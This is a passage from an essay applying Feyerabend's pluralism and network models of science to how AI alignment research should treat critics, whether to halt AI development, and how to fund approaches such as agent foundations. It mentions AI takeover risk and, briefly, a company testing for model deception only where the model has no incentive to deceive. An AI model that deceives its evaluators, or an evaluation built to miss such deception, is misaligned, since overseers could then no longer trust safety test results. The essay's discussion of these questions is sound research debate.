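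People who worry about other harms can also appeal to high stakes. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) responds to the argument that safety researchers should study only existential risks because those have the highest stakes. It borrows Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which gradual damage eventually leads to catastrophe. It argues that declining shared prosperity, worse learning and unequal access to AI might polarise and destabilise societies to that point. The paper also objects that people are bad at assessing long-term catastrophic risks from AI. That is probably true, but it applies equally to the paper's own threat-model argument, which has several uncertain steps between the labour market and catastrophe.

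### Manufactured dissent

The remaining reason to treat critics differently is that somebody may have paid them to create doubt. The tobacco industry, for example, funded studies that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Biddle and Leuschner look for a way to recognise harmful dissent without condemning the useful kind. They begin with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting a major United Nations report on climate change. The offer seems clearly wrong, but they find the obvious explanations of why it is wrong inadequate. Scientists often set out to get a particular result. People who want money or fame can also do good science, and their ambition may even spread them usefully across different lines of research. Research would suffer if people cared only about money or politics, but outsiders can seldom prove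 that anyone does. This is a good reason to stop arguing over whether Mechanize's founders or MIRI's staff have worse motives.

Instead, they propose that dissent from a hypothesis impedes the growth of knowledge if four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research is intolerant of risks to producers, at the expense of risks to the public.
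4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

These conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so dissent that fails to meet one of them could still be harmful. Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen, illustrates the second and third. Of the government-funded studies of low doses, 90 percent found an association with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some industry researchers had used a strain of rat particularly insensitive to oestrogen. This broke a standard, spelled out by a panel of toxicologists, that experimenters should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing. Using these rats protected the producers from a false alarm but made it much more likely that a real danger would go unnoticed.

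Whether bad research harms science depends partly on the society in which it is published. In climate science, a well-funded network spreads such work, and scientists waste time answering it or become afraid to state their conclusions. After the *Wall Street Journal* publicised a flawed criticism of Michael Mann's graph of past temperatures, a congressman demanded his computer code, his sources of funding and much else, and Mann had to get legal advice. An equally poor attack on Einstein's account of simultaneity would have almost no effect, because no industry would benefit from it. Biddle and Leuschner accept that the same climate research would do less damage in a society that organised science and regulated industry differently.

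Sceptics about AI risk clearly meet the first condition. The third and fourth might apply to a company that played down a danger, since a false alarm would cost it revenue while a real disaster would harm everyone. If the disaster is extinction, though, the company's owners die too, so the risks are less separate than with bisphenol A. The second condition is hard to meet in a field with so few established standards. A company that tested for deception only where its model had nothing to gain from deceiving would be doing something like testing bisphenol A on insensitive rats, but this would meet the second condition only if researchers had already agreed that such tests were unacceptable. Neither Barnett and colleagues nor Narayanan and Kapoor have broken an agreed rule of method by arguing in public, so the four conditions don't justify refusing them a hearing.

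The conditions also apply only to dissent that favours producers. A campaigner who exaggerated the danger with sloppy experiments would meet the second condition but not the third, because she would be erring on the side of the public. Biddle and Leuschner could call her work bad science, but they would need a different argument to call it harmful.

On Shaw's reading, Feyerabend's pluralism is a view about which theories to pursue, and this suggests a more tolerant response to manufactured dissent. A pluralist would judge dissenters less by who funds them than by how they behave. Nobody has to keep debating a crank, but an expert who refuses to consider criticism is also a crank, even if most of his colleagues agree with him. If all the visible defenders of a view are cranks, the pluralist looks for a better defender and listens to her, because a consensus deserves confidence only when serious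 rivals have had a chance to challenge it and failed.

This reply works poorly against a rich and patient industry, which can hire a new, polite dissenter every month and have papers ghostwritten so that nobody knows whom to question. It is also unclear what a pluralist should do when a view has no respectable defender. That problem hardly arises in the AI debate, because Pope, Barnett and Narayanan all develop their views and answer objections. For now, looking at how critics behave is more useful than applying the four conditions. Biddle and Leuschner's account would become much more useful if AI companies began paying for research designed to miss failures and the field had by then agreed on some standards for testing.

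### Freedom to theorise and freedom to build

Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop developing more advanced AI. A pluralist can reconcile this with pluralism, even though a halt would use the law to stop people from pursuing their ideas, by arguing that freedom to theorise does not include freedom to build. For example, an engineer who publishes a book arguing that bridges need no load tests still may not open an untested bridge to traffic.

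Feyerabend would not have objected to public limits on what scientists build. In *Against Method* he calls for public control of research because he thinks people should examine what science offers and be free to refuse it. In *Science in a Free Society* he complains that people accept scientific theories without voting on them, though he mentions nuclear reactor initiatives as an exception, where someone at least suggested a vote. Training a more powerful AI is more like building a reactor than proposing a theory, and its risks extend to everyone, not only the people who live nearby.

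Feyerabend would have left the decision to the public. Brown's *Against Expertise* examines his claim that free societies should give scientific experts no special authority, and treats it as a serious challenge to philosophers who think expert judgement is indispensable. If the claim is applied to AI, neither company scientists who say their systems are safe nor MIRI researchers who say they aren't should have special authority. So a pluralist may campaign and vote for a halt, but would find it much harder to justify imposing one on a public that had heard the arguments and rejected them. A company that builds a superintelligence without asking anybody has the same difficulty justifying its decision.

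A halt isn't neutral between the theories, though, because people who expect to make AI safe through repeated repair learn by building. A halt would cut off their best source of evidence while theorists could continue their work. Supporters of a halt could let researchers keep studying existing models. But if they also insist that results from weak models prove nothing about strong ones, then nothing anyone learned during the halt could justify ending it. To be consistent, they should say in advance what would. The tests Soares proposed for a mature science of AI minds would be a reasonable start.

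Continuing to build isn't neutral either. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would end the argument by killing the people on both sides.

In machine learning, theory is also hard to separate from building. A paper that explains how to train a model at half the cost contributes to theory and also helps people build models. A halt would restrict theorising if it banned such papers, and might not last if it allowed them. In 2018, MIRI began keeping most of its new research private, partly to avoid helping people build more powerful systems. The worry was reasonable, but outsiders can't criticise a theory they aren't allowed to read, so secret research loses much of the protection that Feyerabend's argument would otherwise give it.

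### What defenders owe their critics

A defender of conceptual alignment research should judge her critics by the standards she wants applied to her own work. If she excuses the lack of experiments in agent foundations, she can't reject *AI as Normal Technology* for having no experiments on superintelligence. She can still object that it is vague, or that AI will spread faster than electricity did, because she too should have to answer objections of that kind.

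She presumably wants funding as well as tolerance, so she should support both for her critics. If she argues that a foundation should support a few long shots, at least one of them should be research that might show the danger is smaller than she thinks. She should also know the views she rejects. Feyerabend's supposed defence of astrology was mostly an attack on scientists who condemned it without studying it, and he would have criticised an alignment researcher just as harshly for knowing the sceptics only from hostile summaries. If she can say which of the sceptics' claims would change her mind, they will know where to direct their work.

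She doesn't have to believe them, give every opinion equal money or answer the same point ten times.

Critics who accept these terms have the same obligations to her. Barnett, for instance, can't treat a lack of tested predictions as fatal to the theory of alien drives but minor in his own account of how a superintelligence would behave. A critic can avoid these obligations by rejecting pluralism and demanding experiments from everyone, including himself. That position is consistent, but it would leave him with no grounds for confidence that advanced AI will turn out well.

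## Whether a field gains from many theories, and at what cost

A field that tolerates speculative theories, their rivals and their critics will spend much of its effort on ideas that turn out to be wrong. Feyerabend thought this was worthwhile, but his historical examples can't show how often having many theories helps a field. Philosophers have since built computer models of scientific communities to find out when it does.

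### Learning the wrong thing together

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the history of stomach ulcer research to introduce the best-known model. For decades, doctors considered both excess acid and bacteria as possible causes. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients whose biopsies he had examined. On Zollman's account, this persuaded nearly everyone to drop the bacterial theory for about twenty years. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering that this bacterium is the main cause of ulcers. Nobody had to behave badly for the field to make this mistake, because researchers were relying on a large, careful study.

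In the model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between two treatments, one of which is slightly better. She tries her favourite 1,000 times, then looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Her new estimate of how often a treatment works is

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

where s is the number of successes she has seen in n trials, and a and b represent her starting opinion, as if she had already seen a successes and b failures. In the next round she uses whichever treatment now has the higher estimate.

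The two success rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, while chance typically moves the result of 1,000 trials by about 1.6 points, so the better treatment often looks worse. If everyone sees everyone else's results, the whole community can abandon the better treatment at once after a run of bad luck. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the scientists are arranged in a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results, some of them will probably not see the misleading results and will keep using the better treatment. Their data can eventually lead the others to return to it.

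So the model supports Feyerabend's attack on the autonomy principle, because Zollman's scientists can't discover their mistake unless somebody keeps working on the alternative.

Stubbornness, like isolation, can keep a community from settling on one theory too soon. When Zollman gave his scientists very strong starting opinions, the fully connected community did best and the ring did worst, because 10,000 rounds were not enough for the ring's members to agree. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough to prevent a hasty mistake and then ends. Isolation and stubbornness together make it last too long. If the complaints about the alignment community's insularity are fair, its members should be wary of adding much tenacity.

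### How narrow the conditions are

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) compares the ring with the fully connected community in an earlier version of Zollman's model, using a much wider range of settings and running each at least 10,000 times. A smaller test of the 2010 version gave similar results.

With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time and the other worked 50 percent. The advantage disappeared when the better treatment's success rate reached 52.5 percent. Larger communities also reduced the advantage, while smaller batches of data increased it. With 100 scientists and the original tiny difference between treatments, the connected community settled on the better one in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring did so in every run. But the connected community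 took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the connected community would take less than two years and the ring about 165.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that isolation helps only when learning is especially hard, with few researchers, little data and two options of almost equal quality. Even then, they would prefer some stubborn or exploratory scientists to less communication. They accept that a community needs a period of diversity, since this held in all the models they discuss. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) used a different kind of model, in which scientists search a landscape of possible approaches, and also found that diversity helped only when the problems were hard enough.

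Defenders of conceptual alignment research could welcome these results. Their field has a few dozen people, very little data and theories that are hard to tell apart, which seem to be just the conditions under which hasty agreement is dangerous.

I would be a mistake to lean on this heavily, though.

The scientists in the model get 1,000 unbiased results every round, and their diversity is useful because those results eventually show which treatment is better. Agent foundations has no comparable stream of results, so its diversity might never end. Mistakes in the model also do little harm. In the original settings, a community that settles on the worse treatment cures one fewer patient in every thousand, whereas people worry about alignment because a wrong choice might kill everyone.

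### Agents that hold two theories at once

The scientists in Zollman's model choose between treatments, but a theory is more complicated than a treatment. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) start from Feyerabend and build a model that includes theories. Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. Under the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so what is left should weigh less, whereas under the oxygen theory, burning absorbs something, so what is left should weigh more.

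A pluralist agent in this model keeps both theories. It assigns each one a probability and holds separate beliefs about what the world is like if that theory is true. Every observation raises the odds of whichever theory predicted it better. A monist agent has a single set of estimates for combustion, gas uptake and change in mass, with no theories to choose between. Hallgren and colleagues ran each of their main simulations 50 times.

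In the first, sixteen pluralist agents in full contact saw mass fall for 80 rounds and then rise. They came to favour phlogiston, became uncertain after the change, and then switched to oxygen. The switch took time because the new evidence had to outweigh the old. For instance, if each of the first 80 observations multiplied the odds on phlogiston by 1.1, phlogiston would be ahead by about 2,000 to 1, and it would take another 80 equally strong observations favouring oxygen to bring the theories level.

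In the second simulation, the oxygen theory matched the simulated world throughout, but eight agents observed only gas uptake and the other eight observed only changes in mass. All the agents shared what they thought each theory predicted, and gave 5 percent of the weight to the other group. The gas observers still favoured phlogiston. When the agents also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

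The third used 24 agents. After the evidence changed, four of them saw it clearly and the other twenty saw only a faint version. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory when the agents shared how much they supported each theory. When the agents kept that support private, the twenty did not become that certain within the 600 rounds. They switched even more slowly when the agents shared only predictions than when they did not communicate.

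Hallgren and colleagues tentatively conclude that models of science need pluralist agents. This is partly true by construction, since a monist agent has no number for how much it favours a theory and so can't share one. The simulations don't test whether diversity helps, because both theories stay available throughout and the agents never choose an experiment or invent an alternative. No agent can therefore lose anything by dropping a theory too early. Hallgren and colleagues explicitly acknowledge that their paper does not establish that pluralism improves discovery.

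It adds something to Zollman's result. Sharing verdicts helped here because four agents had good evidence, while sharing results hurt Zollman's community because misleading evidence spread. Alignment researchers who tell each other which theory they favour could be in either position, and none of them can see the answer as clearly as those four agents did.

### Dividing a hundred researchers

A simpler calculation leaves out communication and asks how to divide people between two approaches. Suppose a field has 100 researchers. If n of them work on approach A, it succeeds with probability

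0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

and if n of them work on approach B, it succeeds with probability

0.1(1 − e^(−n/10))

A's chance of success never exceeds 60 percent and B's never exceeds 10 percent, however many people join. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that each chance levels off, because the first few researchers usually add more than the last few. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is p(A) + p(B) − p(A) × p(B).

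| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6 percent |
| 85 | 15 | 62.3 percent |
| 79 | 21 | 62.5 percent |
| 50 | 50 | 59.5 percent |

Moving 15 people to B lowers A's chance of success by less than half a percentage point, since A already has more people than it can use well. B then has a 7.8 percent chance of success, which matters in the 41 percent of cases where A fails, so B adds about 3.2 points to the chance that at least one approach succeeds. The best split is close to 79 people on A and 21 on B. An equal split is slightly worse than putting everyone on A, so the calculation supports giving a minority approach some people, but not an equal share.

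It favours even that only if the field is large enough. With 20 researchers, putting everyone on A gives 37.9 percent, and moving three of them to B reduces this to 36.1 percent. On these curves, moving even one researcher to B doesn't raise the figure until the field has about 36 people.

The gain also depends on how the two theories' chances of success are related. If B could succeed only when A did, perhaps because both relied on the same assumption about how AI systems learn, the 15 people would add nothing and the total would be 59.1 percent. If B could succeed only when A failed, the total would be 66.9 percent. A theory that contradicts the dominant one is therefore a better hedge than a variation on it, which is a reason to prefer Feyerabend's kind of proliferation to a collection of similar projects.

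The calculation also leaves out Feyerabend's main argument, that rivals help people test the theory they already have. Suppose B never works, but its researchers' criticism helps the people working on A. Raising A's ceiling from 60 percent to 60.5 would be enough to justify the 15 researchers. That is a small improvement, but it requires criticism that the people working on A can use, and a group that never talks to them won't produce it.

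### When B cannot succeed in time

Suppose A would be ready before anyone builds a dangerous AI, but B would not. The 85/15 split then gives 59.1 percent, compared with 59.6 percent if everyone works on A, so the earlier gain from splitting becomes a small loss.

People rarely know the deadline, however. If there is a probability q that B has enough time, the split gives

59.1 + 3.2q percent

which beats 59.6 when q is more than about 14 percent. So a funder who thinks there is a one in four chance of enough time should still put some people on B, though fewer than if she were certain. Most of this depends on how little A needs the extra people. If A were short of researchers, a short deadline would count against B much more heavily.

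This drawback is awkward for defenders of agent foundations, because many of them expect powerful AI soon. Feyerabend's point that a losing theory may yet recover does not help someone who expects a catastrophe first. Christiano's estimate for ARC is a better model for justifying speculative research because it has a deadline.

Diversity itself can also cause delay. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that arrangements that keep a community diverse can do harm by stopping it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. The ring of 100 scientists that took 1,977 rounds is an extreme case. If alignment researchers found a good method two years before they needed it but spent three years debating its rivals, their pluralism would be disastrous because they would adopt the method a year too late.

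### How a follower of Feyerabend would hand out money

The calculation with A and B follows a formula from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Its obvious weakness is that nobody knows the curves. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, makes this objection to Kitcher and to several similar models, which all assume that people can predict fairly accurately what research will discover. Kitcher gives his imaginary planner this knowledge without saying how a real planner could get it.

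Shaw argues, as he does in his later work on pursuit, that people judge a new idea by standards the idea may overturn. He adds that nobody ever finishes learning what an idea is worth. He also cites evidence that expert reviewers are conservative. In an analysis of 32,546 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, novelty independently contributed 1.4 points and significance 6.7.

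He tentatively proposes a lottery instead. Reviewers would remove the proposals from cranks, and every remaining proposal would have the same chance of being funded. This would also save effort. By one estimate that Shaw cites, researchers spent 550 working years on the proposals they submitted to a single Australian funder in March 2012.

A lottery is good for proliferation but very bad for tenacity. If a fifth of proposals win each year and a project needs to win five years running, its chance of surviving is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Shaw therefore wants separate funding for established programmes, through long grants or many small ones, and he thinks predictions about these programmes are more reliable. Drawing on Peirce, he expects costs to rise and discoveries to become less valuable as a programme ages, so funders can reconsider at each stage. He admits that the evidence for this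 is too messy to base policy on.

His proposal would not favour agent foundations. If its researchers submitted 5 of the 100 proposals that passed the first screening, they could expect 5 percent of the grants. They could get more grants by splitting their work into more proposals, so a real lottery would have to prevent that. If they said that agent foundations was an established programme, a funder could ask what it had achieved since MIRI started.

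The first step, separating cranks from reasonable researchers, might be harder in alignment than Shaw expects. He thinks the grey area between the two is small, but some critics would call famous alignment theorists cranks, and the theorists might say the same of those critics. Judging people by whether they develop their ideas and answer objections would help, but someone would still have to decide who meets that standard.

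Shaw also makes an exception for urgent problems, allowing predicted results by a certain date to justify some of the funding. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, alignment is as urgent as a problem can be. So a defender of speculative alignment research who uses their argument to ask for money can't object on Feyerabend's grounds when the funder asks what results she expects by a given date. Because useful discoveries often come from unrelated fields, Shaw would limit the exception to part of the budget, leaving money for a few long shots even in an emergency.

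### An incubator for new approaches

Shimi tried to put pluralism into practice in 2022, and Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) sets out his reasoning. He thought that no existing approach was likely to solve the whole problem, and that important discoveries often come from combining partial results from many approaches. But newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions, while anyone who started alone got almost no feedback.

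His remedy was Refine, a three-month programme that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for and Conjecture hosted. It had five participants, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people come to know anything about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing up the results. Shimi was a general mentor, so that the participants wouldn't simply inherit a specialist's agenda. Five established researchers, including Hubinger and Wentworth, agreed to assess at least some of the work.

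The Refine pilot aimed to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi reports that none of the five participants became one, so the pilot failed by that measure. Participants said they had got a lot out of the programme, and he was pleased with some of the other results. He blames himself for much of the failure. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thinks he should have selected harder for independence and spent more time finding holes in people's models of the problem.

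Zero successes among five participants is weak evidence about incubators, because a programme that succeeded with a third of its participants would still have a 13 percent chance of failing with all five. Feyerabend would have added that three months is very little time to develop a new theory. But the failure does illustrate that a funder can't get diversity just by paying for it. If everyone who applies has read the same essays, the new approaches may share the assumptions of the old ones, and the calculation with A and B showed how much that reduces their value.

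Shimi, who had started out as one of the field's keenest pluralists, ended up doubting the aim as well. Conjecture planned no second cohort, partly because doing it properly would take more effort and partly because another programme was already training conceptual researchers well. Shimi had also come to think that creating new researchers passes the hard questions on to somebody else. He wrote that this might be right with plenty of time, because the benefits would compound. Then he repeated the deadline argument: with less time, and a plan of his own that he thought promising, he preferred to work on the problem directly.

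### What conceptual work costs now

The best-known funding totals are too broad to show how much conceptual alignment research received in 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving's $205 million, for example, covers much more than theory. As a rough estimate from headcount, 40 people doing pure agent foundations research at an assumed $150,000 each would cost about $6 million a year.

The $100–150 million that Sequent hopes to raise would pay for 17 to 25 years of that, but Sequent plans to combine theory with experiments, and it may not raise the money. If it succeeds, the usual complaint that nobody pays for theory will be harder to defend, but theorists who don't want to work with experiments may still find it hard to get a grant.

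*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* suggests that funding bodies could coordinate research topics, and a large foundation is well placed to notice when no one is working on an approach. But if one foundation dominates a field and makes a mistake, everyone who depends on it makes the same one, much as Palmer's readers did. Several funders who disagreed with each other would be safer than one with an official policy of diversity.

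### Why agent foundations?

Suppose a funder accepts all of this and sets aside 15 of her 100 researchers for unpopular approaches. She still has no reason to choose agent foundations over other unpopular approaches, such as research on how human values form, safety engineering borrowed from aviation, or the theory that AI will spread too slowly to cause a catastrophe.

The argument for diversity also counts against giving agent foundations the whole share. If three unpopular approaches were independent and each had the same curve as B, putting five people on each would bring the total to 63.8 percent, compared with 62.3 percent for putting fifteen on one. Spreading people out could do worse if a theory needs a dozen researchers before it makes progress. Shaw also notes that Feyerabend never explained how to balance starting new theories against developing old ones. But a case for concentrating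 on one approach has to rest on facts about that approach.

Very few people work on agent foundations, so another researcher might add a lot, and its methods differ enough from those of the AI companies that it may not fail for the same reasons. But MIRI gave up on it after years of work, and many of its results don't contradict anyone's views, so it may contribute little of the criticism that would make a rival approach useful even if it failed.

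A funder could ask its researchers to name an assumption behind current alignment methods that their work might show to be false, and to say when they expect to know. Those with good answers would have a better claim to one of the fifteen places than those who only pointed out that the field needs variety.
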